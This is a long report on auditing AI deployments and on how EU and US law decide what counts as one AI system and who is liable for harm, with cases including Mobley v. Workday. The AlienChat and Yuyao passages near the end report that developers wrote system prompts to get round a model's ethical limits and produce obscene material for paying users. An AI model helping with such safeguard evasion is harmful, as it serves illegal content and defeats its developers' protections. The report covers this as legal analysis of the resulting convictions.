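These rules track changes to the model more closely than changes to the rest of the configuration. Chan and colleagues treat the system's standing instructions as an attribute, so a vendor might rewrite them without changing the system code. An auditor should therefore record instructions and filters separately. Services with a router are also hard to identify because the underlying model can change from one request to the next. The identifier could cover the whole service if each response also included the name of the model that produced it, as responses from Anthropic's interface do.

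A provider can apply the rules only to changes it can detect. A customer might combine answers from two services in its own software, and neither provider would know that a composite system existed. The linked documents may also be out of date. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original system card.

Identifiers for individual conversations carry privacy risks, since others could use them to follow someone's activity. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with them, and think they are most justified where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people. Most audits would need only the system code and a record of the configuration. The instance code would be more useful to someone investigating a single wrong note.

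### The cost of auditing every deployment

Auditing every deployment in detail could cost customers more than they would gain. If a full audit costs $30,000, the vendor's forty customers would spend $1.2 million between them, and a small clinic might give up a useful tool to avoid its share. Mökander and colleagues partly accept this objection. They want governance and model audits to be compulsory for companies that design and distribute large language models, but recommend using application audits more selectively.

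Customers can share much of the audit work. Suppose an audit of the model and the vendor's three standard products costs $200,000. Eight clinics together pay $240,000 for full audits of their own deployments, and the other 32 customers each spend $1,000 checking that their configuration and users match those in the shared audit. The total is $472,000, or 39 percent of the original bill. These figures are invented, but sharing should save a lot wherever most customers use a standard configuration.

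Auditing only the largest deployments would be a mistake. In the hiring example, employers selected 60 fewer women than men overall, and employer B accounted for 40 of that difference with only a sixth of the applicants. Full audits are more useful where an error would do the most harm, or where a deployment differs most from those an auditor has already examined.

An employer that already uses a hiring tool must give the auditor its own data before relying on a pooled audit. The auditor could therefore supply some of the missing detail with little extra work by publishing each employer's ratio beside the pooled one, with a warning where the numbers are small.

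### A scope statement for three uses of one model

The scope statement below is for a hypothetical general-purpose model, version 4.1, used in a game, a clinic and an invoice office. In each setting, the audit examines the whole deployment, and its findings expire after a year.

| | Game | Clinic | Invoice office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model 4.1, story instructions 12, content filter 3 | Model 4.1, note instructions 7, link to patient records | Model 4.1, reading instructions 5, supplier list |
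| Purpose | Dialogue for fictional characters | Draft notes for a doctor to check and sign | Reading the supplier, date and amount |
| Outside the scope | Advice on players' real problems | Diagnosis and choice of treatment | Approval of payments |
| Population | English-speaking players aged 13 or over | Adult patients of 14 doctors | Invoices in English and German |
| Period of the data | May 2026 | March to May 2026 | April 2026 |
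| Standard | Under 1 in 10,000 replies breaks the content rules | Under 1 in 200 notes has a wrong drug or dose | Under 1 in 100 invoices has a wrong entry |

The standards determine how much testing each deployment needs. If a test finds no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, so the game needs a test of about 30,000 replies, the clinic about 600 notes and the office about 300 invoices. The clinic's test could still be the most expensive, because doctors have to read the notes, while software can screen most of the game's replies.

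Findings about the parameters apply to all three deployments. If model 4.1 confuses days and months in dates, the error could put a wrong date in a patient's history or make a payment late, but would rarely matter in a game. But the clinic's rate of wrong doses and the office's rate of wrong invoice entries each apply only to the deployment where they were measured.

A new model version reopens all three audits, although the auditor can reuse the old tests. Most other changes affect a single deployment. The game studio should repeat its content tests after rewriting the story instructions or changing the filter. The clinic needs a new sample if it begins treating children or lets nurses sign the notes. If it wants the tool to suggest diagnoses, it needs both a new sample and a new standard. The office has to test Japanese invoices before accepting them, but it can add a supplier to its list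 without a new audit if the scope statement classes such additions as routine. If the office discovers the date error, the clinic should recheck the dates in its own notes even though its configuration has not changed.

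## How European and US regulators decide what is one system

Regulators have to work with the categories in the law, whereas an auditor can agree with a client on what to examine. Both the European Union and the United States start from what a provider intends a system to do. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in most industries, also has rules for the models that systems are built on. The US has no comparable general law. Its most developed rules come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, including software.

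### Three categories in the EU AI Act

The Act treats general-purpose models, general-purpose systems and high-risk systems separately. One product can involve all three.

| Category | What falls into it | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Roughly, a model that took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |
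| General-purpose system | A system built on such a model that can serve many purposes | Transparency, such as marking generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on sale |
| High-risk system | A system intended for a sensitive use on the Act's list, or one with a safety role in certain regulated products | Risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |

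The figure of 10²³ comes from Commission guidelines, as reported in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which include screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients. A conformity assessment shows whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. Providers can carry out the assessment themselves for most uses in Annex III, but many medical devices need an independent body to do it.

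The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that this amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that it is in force. Nobody has yet had to apply the high-risk rules, so arguments about them rest on legal texts and hypothetical cases.

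Under the Omnibus, supervision also depends on whether the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. If so, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the system. National authorities supervise most others. Two hiring tools that run on the same model and do the same job could therefore have different supervisors. Medical devices are among the exceptions, and national authorities supervise them regardless of who developed the model.

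Regulatory action against an AI system may leave a problem in the underlying model unfixed. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data to train the model behind it. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model.

### How intended purpose decides the duties

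Under the EU AI Act, a provider sets a system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The same parameters can therefore be part of a high-risk system in one product but not in another.

Intended purpose is hard to determine for a chatbot that people can use for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially when the system can do the high-risk task and people are likely to use it that way. If a provider's terms of service excluded hiring but its advertisements showed the chatbot ranking job applicants, hiring would still count as part of the intended purpose.

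The draft gives chatbot companies a strong reason to state what their products are not for, which would also help auditors decide what to test. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Businesses had until 23 July 2026 to propose changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, a system can be high-risk even if a person checks its output, as when a nurse confirms every decision made by a triage tool.

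*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a less clear case, in which a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience, but they still rank the candidates themselves. Nobody at the company decided to introduce a hiring system. If the threshold for becoming a provider of a high-risk system is low, many ordinary employers could cross it in this way.

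The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, which might include the summaries, but Osborne Clarke warns that the exemptions for Annex III systems could be narrower than many providers expect. Comparing candidates seems much closer to the listed use than summarizing does, since a comparison can easily determine who gets an interview. Schnurr adds that an AI agent might start such a task by itself while pursuing a broader goal, and the Act's rule on changes of purpose does not fit that case well because it is based on the assumption that someone chose the new purpose.

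### When an updated system becomes a new one

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, the modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. The recital is broader than the article because it includes changes that only "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

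Schnurr applies the definition to a shop chain that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The chain later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Unless the original assessment covered these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

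- The chain uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly changes accuracy for some demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

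Whether a changed system needs a new assessment depends largely on what the provider wrote in the original one. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after sale from a new assessment, if the provider specified and documented them in advance. A provider who plans for many changes will need fewer new assessments later, but has more to test at the start. Ferrario considers it practically impossible to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI. A provider could still plan more modestly by fixing a set of test cases and the minimum results a new version must achieve.

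In a new assessment, manufacturers can reuse tests of anything the modification did not affect, according to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law.

Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to providers' work. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would give much of the same protection. Schnurr also wants routine updates to remain outside the rule on substantial modifications. This would benefit the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Excluding routine updates is still sensible, because providers would put off repairs if each one required a new assessment.

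The definition works less well when systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's software to detect deterioration afterwards. The second system sets looser alarm thresholds for patients with low risk scores. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer patient data, as its plan allows. The monitoring software now receives scores based on different patients from those in its tests, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Probably neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The vendors' duty to monitor their products after sale might reveal the problem, but only if someone looks at the two systems together.

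### When another company becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company that did not develop a system takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

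The first case requires no technical change. For example, a reseller that puts its own label on an unaltered triage tool becomes the provider and has to answer to the regulator, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing where relevant. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that a separate duty on component suppliers has no such exception, so a developer that forbids high-risk uses might still have to help. The Act does not seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

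The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a different test for changes to a general-purpose model. According to a passage quoted by PYMNTS, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model.

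If a developer used 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, the threshold is one-third of that, or 10²⁴. A hospital group that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁰ calculations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, does not become the model's provider. It could still become the provider of a high-risk system by turning the model into a triage tool. If a company does not know how much computation was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of 10²³, or one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

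A company above the threshold usually has to document only its own modification and the data it added. If the model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's own later changes belong to the same model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore further train a model with half as much computation as the original training used and legally still have the same model, while a customer who did the same work would become the provider of a modified model. This makes sense for assigning duties, because the developer already has them, but it is a poor guide to whether old test results still apply.

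Computation is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed, since a short round of fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards. The Commission treats the threshold as indicative, so it can still consider the effects of a small modification.

### Two systems on sale at the same time

The rules on modification determine when a changed system counts as a new one. Ferrario argues that the Act has no equivalent test for whether two high-risk systems on the market at once are the same. It largely leaves that question to EU laws on particular kinds of product, which do not cover stand-alone systems such as hiring software.

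Ferrario describes three situations in which it matters whether two products are the same system. After a serious incident, an authority has to decide whether a correction or withdrawal should extend to systems sold as different products. Resellers may offer one system under several names, which scatters its test records and incident reports. A public body comparing bids needs to know whether a more expensive version is really different, as in the dispute over the two airport systems.

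The Omnibus has filled a small part of this gap. High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same "type and model" also qualify for the exemption if the design is unchanged. "Model" here means a product model, as with cars, not a set of trained parameters. Copies of a triage tool at two hospitals would therefore count as the same type and model. But the recital applies only to this transition and gives no test for whether two differently named products are the same type.

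EU medical device law has a more detailed test, called equivalence. A manufacturer may rely on clinical data from another device if it can show that the two are similar technically (design and method of operation), biologically (materials that touch the body) and clinically (condition, patients and purpose). The manufacturer also needs enough access to the other device's data to support its claim. For software, under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, the comparison covers how the algorithm works and performs, and the code need not be identical.

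Equivalence lets a manufacturer reuse evidence, but the two devices remain legally separate. Ferrario objects that the test relies on imprecise words such as "similar" and compares whole products instead of the AI components inside them. Two heart monitors might be equivalent even if different companies wrote their software, and two otherwise unrelated devices might contain the same open-source model.

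The lack of a general test of sameness probably matters least in procurement, because a buyer can define in the tender which differences are worth paying for. In a recall, such a test could even mislead an authority, which needs to find every product that contains the faulty model, whatever its purpose. Resold versions are a more serious problem. Each reseller may become a provider with its own records, and an authority that receives complaints about two product names may not realise that they concern the same software. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems. If every entry had to name the original product and the model version, authorities could trace most such cases without a legal definition of sameness.

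### How the FDA reviews medical software

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency judges that intention from labels, advertising and other evidence, and authorises each device for a stated intended use. A general-purpose model has no single medical use, so the FDA authorises a product built on the model rather than the model itself.

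Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker compares a new device with one already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. US law therefore provides the kind of comparison between coexisting products that Ferrario finds missing from the AI Act, although the two remain separate devices. Small differences can add up, because the older device may itself have qualified by comparison with an even older one.

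After clearance, the maker needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". FDA guidance asks for three parts:

1. The maker describes the planned changes.
2. It sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the results a new version must achieve.
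3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks.

The maker can then release any version that follows the plan without making another submission. A plan might allow yearly retraining on scans from new hospitals as long as the software still detects at least 90 percent of fractures in a fixed test set. It would not normally allow the maker to add detection of a new disease. The AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes. The FDA reviews these plans before they take effect, whereas EU providers assess their own for most of the uses in Annex III.

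One product can also combine functions that need review with others that do not. The FDA's 2020 guidance on such products treats each distinct purpose as a separate function. If a hospital program analysed heart rhythms and scheduled appointments, the FDA would review the heart analysis but not the scheduling. The maker would still have to check whether the scheduling could interfere with the analysis, perhaps by slowing down their shared computer.

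Aidoc, which makes software for medical scans, has obtained clearance for several uses of one foundation model, CARE. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. In 2025 the FDA cleared software built on CARE that flags suspected rib fractures on CT scans. In January 2026 Aidoc announced clearance for software that flags 11 more conditions on abdominal CT scans. Aidoc combined these with three uses that were already cleared. The software alerts radiologists to scans they should read sooner, and the radiologists make the diagnosis.

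For this type of software, the FDA reviews the algorithm's design and tests of whether it flags the claimed conditions correctly and quickly enough to be useful. The clearances cover specific conditions and kinds of scan, not Aidoc's CARE model as a whole. If the model could also recognise a fifteenth abdominal condition, Aidoc would need authorisation before selling it for that use. Sharing a model probably reduces development costs, but good results on one condition do not establish accuracy on another. Retraining the shared model could affect all the uses at once.

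The FDA does not review most general chatbots, even though many people ask them about symptoms. A chatbot is not normally a medical device if the company offers it for any kind of question and does not promote it for diagnosis or treatment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement does not bind the FDA if other evidence points to a medical purpose. US law also exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. That exemption does not cover software that advises patients.

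A specialised symptom checker may therefore need authorisation while a general chatbot that answers the same questions does not. This is reasonable if the FDA's job is to hold companies to what they claim, but it does little to protect patients who rely on the chatbot anyway.

### A chatbot, a triage tool and an update

Suppose that in 2029, when all of the EU's high-risk rules apply, a vendor offers a general chatbot in Europe and the US. A second company buys access to the chatbot's model and uses it in a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A year later, the vendor releases a new version of the model.

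| Event | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor offers a general chatbot | The vendor has the duties for a general-purpose model. Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot is not high-risk if all its materials clearly exclude high-risk uses. | The chatbot is not a medical device if the vendor does not intend it for a medical purpose. |
| The second company sells the triage tool | The company is the provider of a high-risk system and has to complete a conformity assessment. | The company needs FDA authorisation for triage. |
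| The vendor updates the model | The chatbot needs no conformity assessment. The triage tool needs a new one if the change is substantial and unplanned. | The chatbot needs no FDA review. The triage tool needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and the plan does not cover it. |

The triage tool would probably be high-risk in the EU, both because Annex III lists emergency triage and because the tool is likely to be a medical device that needs independent assessment. Under the Omnibus, the company would then follow the medical device procedure, which would also cover the AI Act's requirements. If the company only wrote instructions for the model and connected it to patient records, it is not the model's provider, because it did no further training.

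In the US, the company would have to show that the tool works for the patients and staff it is meant for. The chatbot's scores on medical exams would be weak evidence of that. If no comparable device were on the market, the company could not use the 510(k) route and would probably have to apply through De Novo, a procedure for new types of device.

The company could use the same test for model updates in its European and US plans. Suppose a new version must recognise at least 95 percent of emergencies in a fixed set of past cases, both overall and in every age group. The vendor's new version recognises 97 percent overall but only 91 percent among patients over 80, so the company can't release it under either plan. The company can keep the old version, correct the problem or seek a new assessment and authorisation. The vendor can still give the same new version to all its chatbot users without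 either regulator's approval.

The company can keep the old version only if the vendor continues to supply it. Its contract should therefore guarantee a fixed version and enough notice before the vendor withdraws it. Without those terms, the vendor could change the model but keep its name, and the company might unknowingly sell a tool that neither regulator's rules allow.

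## Who is responsible when a deployment causes harm

Suppose the vendor with three products had licensed its model from another company instead of training it, and the model came with the date error. A clinic's notes tool copies the date of an injection from a referral letter as 4 March instead of 3 April. A doctor signs the note, and a nurse gives the next dose a month too soon.

Four parties contributed to the harm, and each has a plausible excuse. The model's developer never saw the clinic's letters and may have warned customers about ambiguous dates. The vendor that built the tool told clinics that a doctor must check every note. The clinic can't inspect the model, and it bought a product that had passed its tests. The doctor signs sixty notes a day and saw nothing odd about the date.

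When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and dividing the work between companies makes it worse. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many thought preventing harm was beyond their power or outside their job, and some assumed it was the job of people earlier or later in the supply chain. These beliefs help explain how a known weakness can pass through several companies without anyone fixing it, though they don't determine who is legally responsible.

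### Control, knowledge, benefit and prevention

Arguments about responsibility mostly rely on four rules. A control rule assigns responsibility to the party whose decision caused the fault, and a knowledge rule assigns it to whoever knew or should have known about the risk. A benefit rule makes those who profit from a product pay for the harm it does, so that its price reflects the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for a prevention rule, which puts the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

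The table applies three of these rules to one fault in each of the vendor's products.

| Fault | Who controlled it | Who knew or should have known | Who could prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes tool misreads a date because of an error the model learned in training | Model developer | Developer, and the vendor once clinics complain | Depends on how many vendors use the model |
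| The customer-service agent promises refunds because its instructions are badly worded | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| The contract assistant quotes an expired clause from a law firm's own files | Law firm | Law firm | Law firm |

The benefit rule doesn't identify one responsible party here, because the developer, the vendor and the customer all gain from each product. It is more useful for deciding how to split the compensation than for finding who caused the harm.

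The other rules differ only on the date. They give the same results for the refund and the expired clause, although both products run on the same model as the notes tool. Suppose the vendor can add a check for ambiguous dates for $20,000, while retraining the model would cost the developer $500,000. If only this vendor uses the model, the check is much cheaper. If more than 25 vendors use it and each would need its own check, retraining is cheaper overall. The case for holding the developer responsible for faults in the parameters therefore gets stronger as more products share the model.

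The doctor was the last person who could have caught the mistake, so the doctor is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A duty to check is reasonable only if the doctor has the original letter and enough time to read it.

### Researchers' proposals and the software industry's

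In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon", meaning that a company usually knows its own suppliers and customers but can't see much further along the chain. They want rules to take account of the whole chain, including the few large providers that many other companies depend on.

The software industry prefers to divide duties by role. BSA, a trade group whose members have included Microsoft, IBM and Workday, argues in *AI Developers and Deployers* (2023) that each party should be responsible for what it can observe. According to the paper, developers can describe how they trained and tested a system but usually don't know how customers use it, while deployers know what the system is for, who supervises it and what complaints it attracts.

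BSA's division works well for the law firm's expired clause. It works less well when a vendor keeps running the software after the sale, because that vendor can often see much of how customers use it. The division also gives each company a reason not to look beyond its own role. But making a developer answer for every use of its model would be too broad, since the developer can't check each law firm's files. A reasonable compromise would hold developers responsible for faults in the parameters and for warning customers about known faults, and hold each later company responsible for what it adds. The EU AI Act similarly mixes separate and shared responsibility, since a company that takes over a provider's duties can usually get help from the original provider.

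### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on a vendor's responsibility concerns Workday, which sells a platform that employers use to advertise jobs and handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to PPC Land's *workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

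In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated on purpose, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent and that its tools had a "disparate impact", meaning they disadvantaged a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

The judge's distinction between an agent and a tool is a version of the control rule. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and ignores the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more, recommending some candidates and rejecting others by its own methods.

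Mobley then asked to bring the age claim as a collective action, which other people can join if they are "similarly situated". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the two tools then in dispute. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job advertisement and from an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleged that the other tool, Workday Assessment Connector, learns which groups an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people from them. Workday told the court that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this.

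Workday argued that its customers use these features too differently for there to be a common policy. Each customer decides whether to turn them on and can ignore the results. Any effect of the Connector would also depend on who already worked for each employer. In effect, Workday treated each customer's deployment as a separate system, while Mobley treated the recommendation system Workday supplied to all of them as one.

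### Why the court accepted a unified policy

Judge Lin granted preliminary certification on 16 May 2025. She limited the group to people whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, with a result other than a recommendation to hire. That result also had to reach the employer or cause an automatic rejection. This addressed Workday's point about customers who leave the features off, because their applicants are not in the group.

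She also held that the system could be a single policy even if its effects varied between employers. Similarly, a court can use statistics to find the net effect of a national company's promotion practices, even when they disadvantage women in only some regions. Evidence common to the whole group could also address whether a disparity came from Workday's algorithms or from employers' own preferences.

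This reasoning is convincing for one algorithm that many employers use. It is weaker if the "system" contains several algorithms, because pooled figures can mislead here as they can in New York's bias audits. A disparity across all the features might come from only one of them, which would not have harmed an older applicant scored only by a different feature.

Preliminary certification only allowed the court to notify people that they could join the lawsuit. The standard of proof at this stage is low, roughly whether the claim is plausible. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated or whether its tools were technically the same system, and Judge Lin expressly left Workday free to show later that its AI does not operate in a unified way.

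### HiredScore, "a separate product"

In April 2024, fourteen months after Mobley sued, Workday bought HiredScore. HiredScore's Spotlight feature rates how well a candidate matches a vacancy, and its Fetch feature suggests existing employees or past applicants for other jobs. Workday wanted to exclude people processed by these features from the collective action. It called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", and said that it could run with any applicant-tracking software, according to HR Dive. Spotlight also considers location, education and years of experience, while Candidate Skills Match concentrates on skills.

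On 29 July 2025 Judge Lin ruled that the HiredScore features were part of Workday's job application platform, so people scored by those features belonged in the collective. She left the differences between the algorithms for a later stage, when Workday could ask her to break up the collective. The People Space's *Workday ordered to reveal AI hiring clients* points out that the collective is defined by what the AI does, not by its brand.

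If Workday's description is accurate, HiredScore and Candidate Skills Match are different systems by structure, training and origin. But Spotlight and Candidate Skills Match do much the same job. Fetch is harder to classify, because someone it fails to suggest may never have applied for the vacancy or known that it existed. As with Ferrario's criteria, whether the tools belong together depends on how broadly someone describes their function.

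### The 2026 rulings

The 2026 rulings settled some points about who can sue and whose conduct matters. On 6 March, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts had allowed such claims for years. The judge also dismissed the California claims because the plaintiffs hadn't stated a connection to the state, and dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma. She allowed the plaintiffs to amend both.

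Both claims survived in June. The amended complaint alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, and that such tools could infer illness from signs like medical leave. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own regulated conduct. A California claim against Workday doesn't depend on first finding a customer liable. This makes it harder for a vendor to defend itself by blaming the customer, though the plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations. The judge struck out a new theory, that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools to hire its own staff, because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add it.

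A ruling on evidence was more favourable to Workday. On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that the company could keep its bias-test data confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's contracts let it release such data under a court order, but gave it no right to obtain the data from customers on demand. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that some of the outside organisations the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday.

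Judge Beeler ordered Workday to hand over government filings about its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the filings could show whether the company knew of possible disparities.

In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases, but Workday disputes this (Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026)). The class action would include everyone who fits its definition, whereas people had to opt in to the age collective, as more than 15,000 did.

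Workday opposed the class on 10 November and asked the court to break up the collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday disputes in its filings that the three features at issue, Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, are a single system. It says that two companies built them, that they learned from different data, and that each customer configures them. It also argues that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

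Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect, because most applications to any employer fail. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance at the same employers before and after they turn a feature on. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

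### The AlienChat case

Workday built or bought the software it sells, whereas two Chinese criminal cases concern people who built an application on a model that someone else had trained. AlienChat's developers launched the AI companion app in Shanghai in 2023 and connected it to a large language model from abroad. Police examined 12,495 conversations from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, as obscene. The obscene conversations came from 141 of the 150 users, according to 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

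In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court found that they had written and modified system prompts, an application's standing instructions, to get round the model's ethical limits (South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026)). It thus held the developers responsible for what they had built around the model.

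The developers appealed, and in January 2026 the appeal court adjourned to get expert opinions on technical issues (Yicai, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). On 3 December it convicted them of producing and disseminating obscene material and kept the same sentences. This judgment is final (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*). Press accounts that day gave the new wording of the offence but not the court's reasons for it.

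A court in the eastern city of Yuyao explained its reasoning more fully in a similar case, described in 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Six people had built a service that bypassed a model's safeguards and produced more than 370,000 images for paying users. They argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that the defendants had real control over the output because users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. The judge said the defendants had turned the underlying model, a general tool with its own safety filters, into a tool for producing obscene material.

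Both decisions follow the control rule, which seems right on the reported facts. The case would be less clear if the model had produced the same material without special instructions. An expert could check this by running a sample of the conversations with and without the application's system prompt. If the obscene share fell from 29 percent to almost nothing without the prompt, then the prompt caused nearly all of the obscene material. If the share barely changed, the model's developer would bear more of the responsibility, although the application's builders would still have chosen the model and sold access to it.

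### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will let people harmed by defective products claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

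In the injection example, the vendor is the manufacturer of the notes tool and the model is a component. If the vendor integrated the model and the model's date error made the tool defective, the patient can claim compensation from the vendor, the model's developer or both. Each is liable for the whole amount, so if the vendor has gone bankrupt, the developer may have to pay all of a €100,000 loss. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the way the vendor designed the tool.

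A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law already defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A clinic group that fine-tuned the notes tool to recommend doses could meet this test. It would not be liable for a defect in a part its changes did not affect, so the vendor and the developer would remain responsible for the old date error.

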